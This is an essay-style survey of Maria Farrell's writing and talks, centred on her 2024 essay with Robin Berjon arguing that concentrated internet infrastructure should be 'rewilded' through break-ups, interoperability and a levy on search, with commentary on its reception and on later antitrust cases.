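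Farrell responded to the film in *Story ate the world. I'm biting back*, on Crooked Timber. She was angrier than in March, and wrote that the people who made the mess were again crowding out those who had suffered from it. She explained that she had chosen a story most readers half knew, so that once they remembered the pigsty they would notice its absence from the executives' accounts. She called such essays test drives for a possible book about how stories limit or widen the futures people can imagine. As evidence that this approach worked, she cited readers who told her she had put into words something that had bothered them, which strongly suggests that the comparison was memorable but doesn't show that it was fair.

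Several commenters doubted that the parable fit. One pointed out that in the Bible the resentful brother is in the wrong, whereas Farrell takes his side. Farrell had partly anticipated this objection in the essay, where she called the father's forgiveness a great way to run a religion and "a lousy way to run everything else". Another commenter noted that the prodigal had only wasted his father's money, which is a poor match for executives whose companies harmed strangers. A third, Ray Davis, thought the parable could help Farrell more than she had realised. The father tells the loyal son that "all that I have" is his, so the brother who stayed keeps the estate. Activists have had no such assurance, and Davis suggested that if they had, nobody would need to object to the prodigal's party.

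### Her remarks on AI

Farrell appears to have published no essay devoted to generative AI. Her fullest comments on AI outside her 2024 essay with Berjon are in *Silicon Valley's worldview is not just an ideology; it's a personality disorder*, a Crooked Timber post of 15 November 2023. She wrote it for the blog's seminar on Silicon Valley's political ideologies, and AI is only one of the post's subjects.

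Farrell lists AI with cryptocurrencies, Facebook's Metaverse and the settlement of Mars as visions that the industry promotes to attract investment and dazzle politicians. She expects AI to damage labour, and accuses the industry more generally of destroying the ability of writers, artists and musicians to earn a living. AI has since become far more capable and more widely used, so it now looks out of place in that list. Her concern about workers and artists still applies if AI succeeds, and may matter more.

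Farrell also argues that warnings about human extinction draw attention away from people whom AI systems already harm, and present the builders of those systems as the best people to control them. She criticises the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton for telling *Rolling Stone* that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, a researcher who had criticised racism and sexism in Google's AI, were less "existentially serious" than machines taking over. Hinton resembles her prodigals because he had left Google that May and begun to warn about the technology he helped create, although he had also expressed some regret about his work. Her argument is a reason to be suspicious of those who benefit from such warnings, but the warnings could still be true, and a government could act on both kinds of harm.

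The post is much harsher than her criticism of Google in 2007, when she compared particular privacy rules. Here she calls the industry's leaders "damaged and cruel" and gives few sources. *Libertarianism for me. Feudalism for thee* (2023), a post on the American group blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, called Farrell's post "amazing", while one Crooked Timber reader said he could not understand it without links to examples.

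Readers looking for her views on AI can easily find those of her brother, Henry Farrell, instead. He contributed a separate piece to the same seminar and co-wrote *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), a paper in *Science* that disputes the idea of large models as intelligent agents.

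## Rewilding the internet with Robin Berjon

Robin Berjon, Farrell's co-author on "We Need To Rewild The Internet", has spent much of his career on web standards, the published specifications that let any browser open any site. He co-edited HTML5, a major revision of the language of web pages, and later led data governance at *The New York Times*. By 2024 he sat on the board of the World Wide Web Consortium, which publishes many web standards, and on a technology panel that advises Britain's data protection regulator. He was also working on the InterPlanetary File System, a way to store and find files across many computers without relying on one company's servers.

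It is unclear how Berjon and Farrell came to write together or how they divided the work. Berjon probably contributed most to the passages on browser funding and privacy signals, because they closely match his other projects.

### From forests to cables

*We Need To Rewild The Internet*, which Farrell and Berjon published in the magazine *Noema* in April 2024, begins with a story about forestry. In the late 18th century, officials in Prussia and Saxony replaced mixed forests with straight rows of a single species. Local people had relied on the old forests for food, grazing and medicine, but the state wanted timber, and uniform trees were easier to count and cut. The first crop made fortunes, but the next trees grew weak, fell in storms and died of disease, because the first crop had used up soil that a varied forest had built over millennia. The anthropologist James C. Scott had made the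 story well known in his book *Seeing Like a State*.

Farrell and Berjon think technology companies have treated the internet the same way. Engineers designed it in layers. Cables carry the data, protocols set the shared rules for moving it, and browsers and websites sit on top. Different organisations ran different layers, so a company that owned the cables could not decide which browser people used. Today someone who watches YouTube in Chrome may depend on Google for the video, the browser, the service that looks up the site's address and part of the undersea cable.

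Two companies often dominate a single layer as well. According to Farrell and Berjon, as of April 2024 Google and Apple had almost 85% of the browser market, and their software ran over 99% of mobile phones. Google handled 84% of searches and Microsoft 3%. Amazon and Microsoft had more than half of the cloud market, and Google and Cloudflare answered about half of all domain name lookups. The browser and phone figures had hardly changed by late 2025, and Amazon and Microsoft still had roughly half of the cloud market. Search shares are now harder to interpret because people ask AI assistants many of their questions, which these figures leave out.

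Farrell and Berjon object to this concentration mainly because it makes the internet fragile. Their example is a fire that David Clark, an engineer who worked on some of the earliest internet protocols, uses to teach the same lesson. On 18 July 2001, a freight train derailed in the Howard Street Tunnel in Baltimore and a wagon of flammable chemicals caught fire. The brick walls held in the heat, which reached nearly 2,000°F (about 1,100°C), and the fire burned for about five days. WorldCom, then the second-largest long-distance phone company in the United States, had prepared for accidents by spreading its traffic over several fibre networks. But because of the local terrain, all of those networks ran through the same tunnel. Internet traffic slowed across the country, and WorldCom's transatlantic phone lines failed.

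WorldCom had redundancy, meaning spare cables, but the spares could all fail for the same reason. Suppose each of three cables has a one in a hundred chance of failing in a given year. If they follow separate routes and fail for unrelated reasons, the chance of losing all three in the same year is one in a million. If they share a tunnel that has a one in a thousand chance each year of a fire that destroys every cable in it, the chance of losing all three is at least one in a thousand. Adding a fourth cable through the same tunnel would barely reduce that risk.

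This example supports a narrower point than the one Farrell and Berjon want to make. WorldCom was already using several networks, but that did not help because the problem was the route. If a government broke up a large network company, its successors could still lay their cables side by side.

Their second example, the October 2016 attack on Dyn, fits better. Hackers took over tens of thousands of baby monitors, security cameras and other devices and used them to flood Dyn, a company that answered domain name lookups for other businesses, with traffic. Amazon, PayPal, CNN and *The New York Times* became unreachable because they were all Dyn customers. Failures at Amazon's cloud service in October 2025 and at Cloudflare that November again took down many unrelated sites at once.

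### The remedies

Farrell and Berjon want governments to break up some services, including search and social media, as the American government eventually did with the telephone company AT&T. They also want governments to force the largest firms to make their products work with those of competitors. Someone who leaves a messaging app loses touch with everyone who stays. If the app had to exchange messages with its rivals, that person could switch to another app and keep messaging them.

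They cite the writer Cory Doctorow, who expects break-ups to take decades and sees interoperability as a quicker way to weaken the largest firms. He also defends "competitive compatibility", in which a newcomer makes its product work with a dominant one without asking permission. The European Union already requires some interoperability, but the results so far are modest. When WhatsApp opened to other messaging services in Europe in late 2025, it started with two small, little-known ones.

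The proposal for funding browsers is more unusual. Browsers are expensive to build, but people can use them for free, mostly because search companies pay to be the default. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 for that position in Safari. Few people change the default, so the payments both fund browsers and protect Google's dominance. If regulators banned the payments, Firefox, one of the few independent browsers, would lose its main income.

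Farrell and Berjon would replace these private deals with a public levy on search engines to pay for browsers and other shared infrastructure. Funding would no longer depend on which search engine a browser promoted, and a new search engine that took customers from Google would take on part of Google's share of the levy. Kardell, Meyer and Berjon called the existing deals "a form of informal taxation" in *How We Fund The Web*, a set of slides from the same year. They added that much of the money never reaches the web, and that it goes to browsers rather than to browser engines, which several browsers may share. They warned that the arrangement could collapse with nothing to replace it.

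The levy has two weak points. If people ask AI assistants instead of search engines, there will be less search revenue to tax. The essay also leaves the spending to "open, transnational, multistakeholder oversight", which is roughly how ICANN describes itself. Farrell complained in 2012 that companies could afford to attend ICANN's meetings and noncommercial users often could not. A body with billions to distribute would attract even more lobbying.

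Their last major remedy is to write laws and technical standards together, with Global Privacy Control (GPC) as their model. A user turns on a setting once, and the browser then sends every site they visit a signal not to sell or share their data. California's 2018 privacy law gave residents the right to refuse such sales, and in July 2021 the state's attorney general told businesses to treat the signal as a valid refusal. A group of experts wrote the specification, with contributions from Berjon. His biographical note beside the essay mentions his part, but the passage recommending GPC does not.

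GPC shows how a law can give force to a standard that companies would otherwise ignore. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case that partly concerned its failure to honour the signal. But when the essay came out, Chrome and Safari, the two most popular browsers, did not support it by default. The concentration that Farrell and Berjon describe therefore held back their own model for years. To address this, California had to pass a second law, in 2025, which requires browsers to offer such a setting from January 2027. GPC protects privacy more directly than it promotes competition, since a site that honours it may still belong to a monopoly.

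Some of Farrell and Berjon's suggestions require no confrontation with the largest firms. They cite internet exchange points as evidence that competitors can run shared infrastructure together. At these points, network operators pass on each other's traffic at little or no cost, often through a non-profit association. Farrell and Berjon also want more public money for research and want universities to refuse funding from technology companies.

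### American enforcement and AI

In early 2024 Farrell and Berjon had some reason to hope for stronger antitrust enforcement. Since the 1970s American courts had mostly intervened against a monopoly only when it raised consumer prices, which a free service rarely does. President Biden took a broader view in his 2021 order on competition. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and Jonathan Kanter, the Justice Department's head of antitrust, were arguing that monopolies also harmed workers and small firms.

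Khan and Kanter were also looking for chokepoints in AI, including chips, data, computing capacity and the products people use to reach AI models. Officials in Washington and Brussels said they would not let a few firms dominate AI as a few had dominated the internet. Farrell and Berjon called this "potentially good news", but thought regulators were concentrating on products the public could see and neglecting the infrastructure underneath.

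Both officials had left office by early 2025, and President Trump revoked Biden's order that August. The court cases continued, partly because the most important ones had begun in 2020, before Biden took office. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. A year later he refused to make it sell Chrome. He banned exclusive deals and ordered Google to share some search data with rivals, but let it keep paying browser makers because he feared that banning these payments would cripple some of them. The levy was meant to solve almost exactly this problem. Google also lost a case over advertising technology in April 2025, and Meta won its case that November. By the end of 2025 no court had ordered any of these companies to break up.

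Mehta's order also barred Google from making exclusive deals for its AI assistant, Gemini, so one court did try to keep an old monopoly from extending into AI. The AI market fits the essay only partly. OpenAI and Anthropic, which now compete with Google to build the strongest models, are newer companies, but both have relied on the established giants for investment and computing capacity.

In the essay, Farrell and Berjon counted it as a success that Amazon abandoned its purchase of iRobot, which makes robot vacuum cleaners, after regulators examined the deal. But iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 and agreed to a takeover by its Chinese manufacturer. Stopping a merger evidently does not guarantee that the smaller company will survive as a competitor, though the bankruptcy does not prove the regulators wrong.

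### How well the ecology fits

The essay's date for the forest story is sound, because Scott placed the beginnings of scientific forestry between about 1765 and 1800. In talks later in 2024, Farrell moved the story to the 17th century, about a hundred years too early. She also turned the officials into greedy lords and added a third harvest, joking that things in European fairy tales come in threes.

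Other details in both versions are less reliable. Grazing, mining and the demand for fuel had already worn down many German forests by 1750, and fear of a timber shortage was one reason for the new methods. Farrell and Berjon write, as Scott did, that Germans coined *Waldsterben*, "forest death", for the failed plantations. The word became common only in the early 1980s, when people used it for damage they blamed on air pollution. Planted conifers also remained a mainstay of German forestry for two centuries. They are vulnerable, though, and drought and bark beetles have killed large areas of spruce since 2018.

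The comparison with soil is a bigger problem. A crop of trees takes nutrients out of the ground, leaving less for the next crop. Google does not use up an open standard by building on it, and a new company can still build on the same standard. But a dominant firm can make the standard less useful, for instance by keeping its customers inside a private system. That harm is serious, but it is more like fencing off a common than exhausting its soil, and it is easier to reverse.

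Farrell and Berjon acknowledge rewilding's best-known failure. In the 1980s the Dutch government tried to restore part of Oostvaardersplassen, about 20 square miles of reclaimed land near Amsterdam, by bringing in hardy cattle and ponies to replace extinct grazing animals. The reserve had no predators, and a planned corridor to another reserve never opened. The herds outgrew their winter food, animals starved in view of the public, and the authorities began culling them in 2018. Farrell and Berjon conclude that the site was too small and too isolated. The same reasoning suggests that small alternative networks will struggle unless interoperability lets their users reach people elsewhere, as the corridor would have let the animals reach another reserve.

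The failure also counts against Farrell's frequent claim in her talks that rewilding means getting out of the way. Her favourite example in the talks is a Scottish hillside that recovered over 25 years after its owners removed the sheep and deer. The Dutch herds needed someone to intervene, and so does a market that one company already controls. The essay is more consistent on this point, since it calls for demolishing structures before anything new can grow.

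The philosopher Georgie Newson defended the word "rewilding" for a similar reason at a workshop in Edinburgh in May 2026. *Rewilding the Web* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) reports that she distrusts talk of "self-organisation" because it suggests letting nature be, an idea so vague that people can use it to justify almost any ideology or intervention. She prefers "rewilding" because it implies continuing regulation in pursuit of diversity. Newson also drew on the historian Lorraine Daston's warning against deriving moral rules from nature. For example, a varied forest may be healthier than a plantation, but that doesn't determine how many search engines a society should have.

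Security is the strongest practical argument for large providers. Farrell and Berjon acknowledge that these companies claim to have more skill and money for resisting attacks, but answer that large companies are also bigger targets. Both claims can be true. The attack on Dyn succeeded because Dyn had so many customers, but the attackers used badly secured devices, and a market of small suppliers could easily contain more of those. Farrell and Berjon do not try to measure which risk is larger, but they accept that most organisations will never go back to running their own mail servers.

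### Reception and the argument about leaving

Published reactions were mostly warm. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who had written about the internet in similar terms, called the essay "absolutely essential" in his blog post *rewilding*. The Internet Society's *We Need To Rewild The Internet* (2024) reprinted its passage on market shares. The essay inspired the Edinburgh workshop, which Farrell and Berjon both attended, and Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist, credits it with prompting his own paper on the ecology of the internet. Farrell and Berjon used examples from before 2024, but Donna Holford-Lovell, a speaker in Edinburgh, gave a newer one. After severe weather in Scotland, the only computer still working was a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist machine that ran its own services, because everything else depended on Microsoft's cloud, which nobody could reach.

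Some of the more useful criticism concerns what engineers can do. The essay accuses most of them of being too close to their employers and too absorbed in detail to see the problem. RFC 9518, a 2023 document on centralisation by the standards expert Mark Nottingham, offers a less damning explanation. Nottingham argued that open standards are not enough to prevent concentration, because much of it has economic causes that standards bodies cannot control. Farrell and Berjon's call for new laws is compatible with this. The document is among the links for Farrell's podcast interview with Davies, in *Break Ground. Plant Seeds. Rewild the Internet!*

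Berjon has become more critical of the Fediverse, a set of independently run social networks that includes Mastodon, which the essay welcomed. In Edinburgh, according to Madhavapeddy, he cited Mastodon as an example of decentralisation that fails because its designers did not put users first. He said that people need tools for governing themselves, which spreading out the servers does not provide. The levy was still on his agenda, and a consortium called Funding the Web had taken it up.

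By autumn 2026, some people were making a more radical proposal, to give up on the internet altogether. Georgetown University's law school raised the idea at a conference in October, and *When, How, and Why to Abandon the Internet* (Hendrix and Rand, 2026) collected short recordings on the question from Berjon and others. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff said "Leave it" and urged people to practise democracy offline. *Wired* ran an article in favour of letting the internet die. In *Evict the Landlords, Not the Internet*, Komaitis (2026) replied that millions of people would recognise the problems the article described, but he rejected its solution.

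In their 2024 essay, Farrell and Berjon firmly favor staying. They treat the internet as infrastructure that other infrastructure depends on, and on that view leaving is hardly an option. Although a person can delete Instagram, a hospital cannot easily stop using networks. People who left would also have less say over the companies still in charge.

### The talks and the book

Farrell developed the idea further in two talks in Sydney, adding a comparison between social media and autocracy. The first was on 28 November 2024, according to Conffab's *Dev Summit 24 Keynote afternoon day 2* (2024), and the second appears to have been the next day. In the first transcript, Conffab's *We Need To Rewild The Internet*, she argues that platforms cut people off from one another until their main relationship is with an algorithm, expose them to disinformation, hide links to outside news and make it hard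 to leave. She says an autocrat does much the same to families, unions and the press, and she sums up who controls the internet as "one fucking guy".

She then asks the platforms' owners five questions that the British politician Tony Benn used to ask anyone powerful: how much power they had, how they got it, whom it served, who could hold them to account, and "How do we get rid of you?"

Benn thought that people who could not answer the last question did not live in a democracy. That question is the most useful part of the talk, because it applies to any owner, whatever his politics. The comparison with autocracy is looser, because a dictator can imprison people who try to leave, while a platform mostly relies on their friends still being there. Farrell also gives little evidence for some of her claims, such as how severely platforms hide links. She exaggerates the failure of July 2024,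 when a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. She told her second audience that it had brought down half of the planet's critical infrastructure. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of those running Windows, though they included many in hospitals and airlines.

The second talk, Conffab's *Rewilding the Internet*, is more about government. Farrell wants the state to separate the internet's layers again, require interoperability and perhaps tax the internet like a utility. She attacked Australia's ban on social media for under-16s, which parliament was passing that week, because it removed children from social media but left the algorithms unchanged. She said a gay teenager in a small town would lose a way to find others.

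In both talks she recommends particular products, something she says she used to avoid, including Signal for messages, DuckDuckGo for search and Mozilla's Firefox for browsing. These choices are sensible, but they show how hard it is to escape the big technology companies. DuckDuckGo relies on Microsoft's search engine, as Farrell mentions, and Mozilla gets most of its income from Google.

On 12 May 2025 she spoke on the subject to network engineers in Lisbon at RIPE 90, a meeting of the people who run much of Europe's internet. In her slides, *Let's rewild the internet* (Farrell, 2025), she repeats Benn's questions and ends by asking the audience what they are growing. Anna Wilson, who works for Ireland's academic network, followed up on the talk later in the meeting. In June Farrell gave a keynote for PublicSpaces, a Dutch group that promotes a public-interest internet. PublicSpaces' *Let's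 Rewild the Internet* lists "hard-right billionaire ownership" among the problems she would address, which is much more partisan than anything in the essay.

*The Best American Science and Nature Writing* selected the essay for its 2025 edition, according to PublicSpaces. The book she has been writing on the same theme has had at least two titles. It is *Rewild the Internet: This is How We Resist Big Tech* in the RIPE Labs note. PublicSpaces calls it *Rewild and Resist*, with a subtitle about using ecology to tame the technology giants, and said it would be published in the US in 2026. By early December 2026 there was no sign of a publisher's listing or a review, so it had probably not come out.
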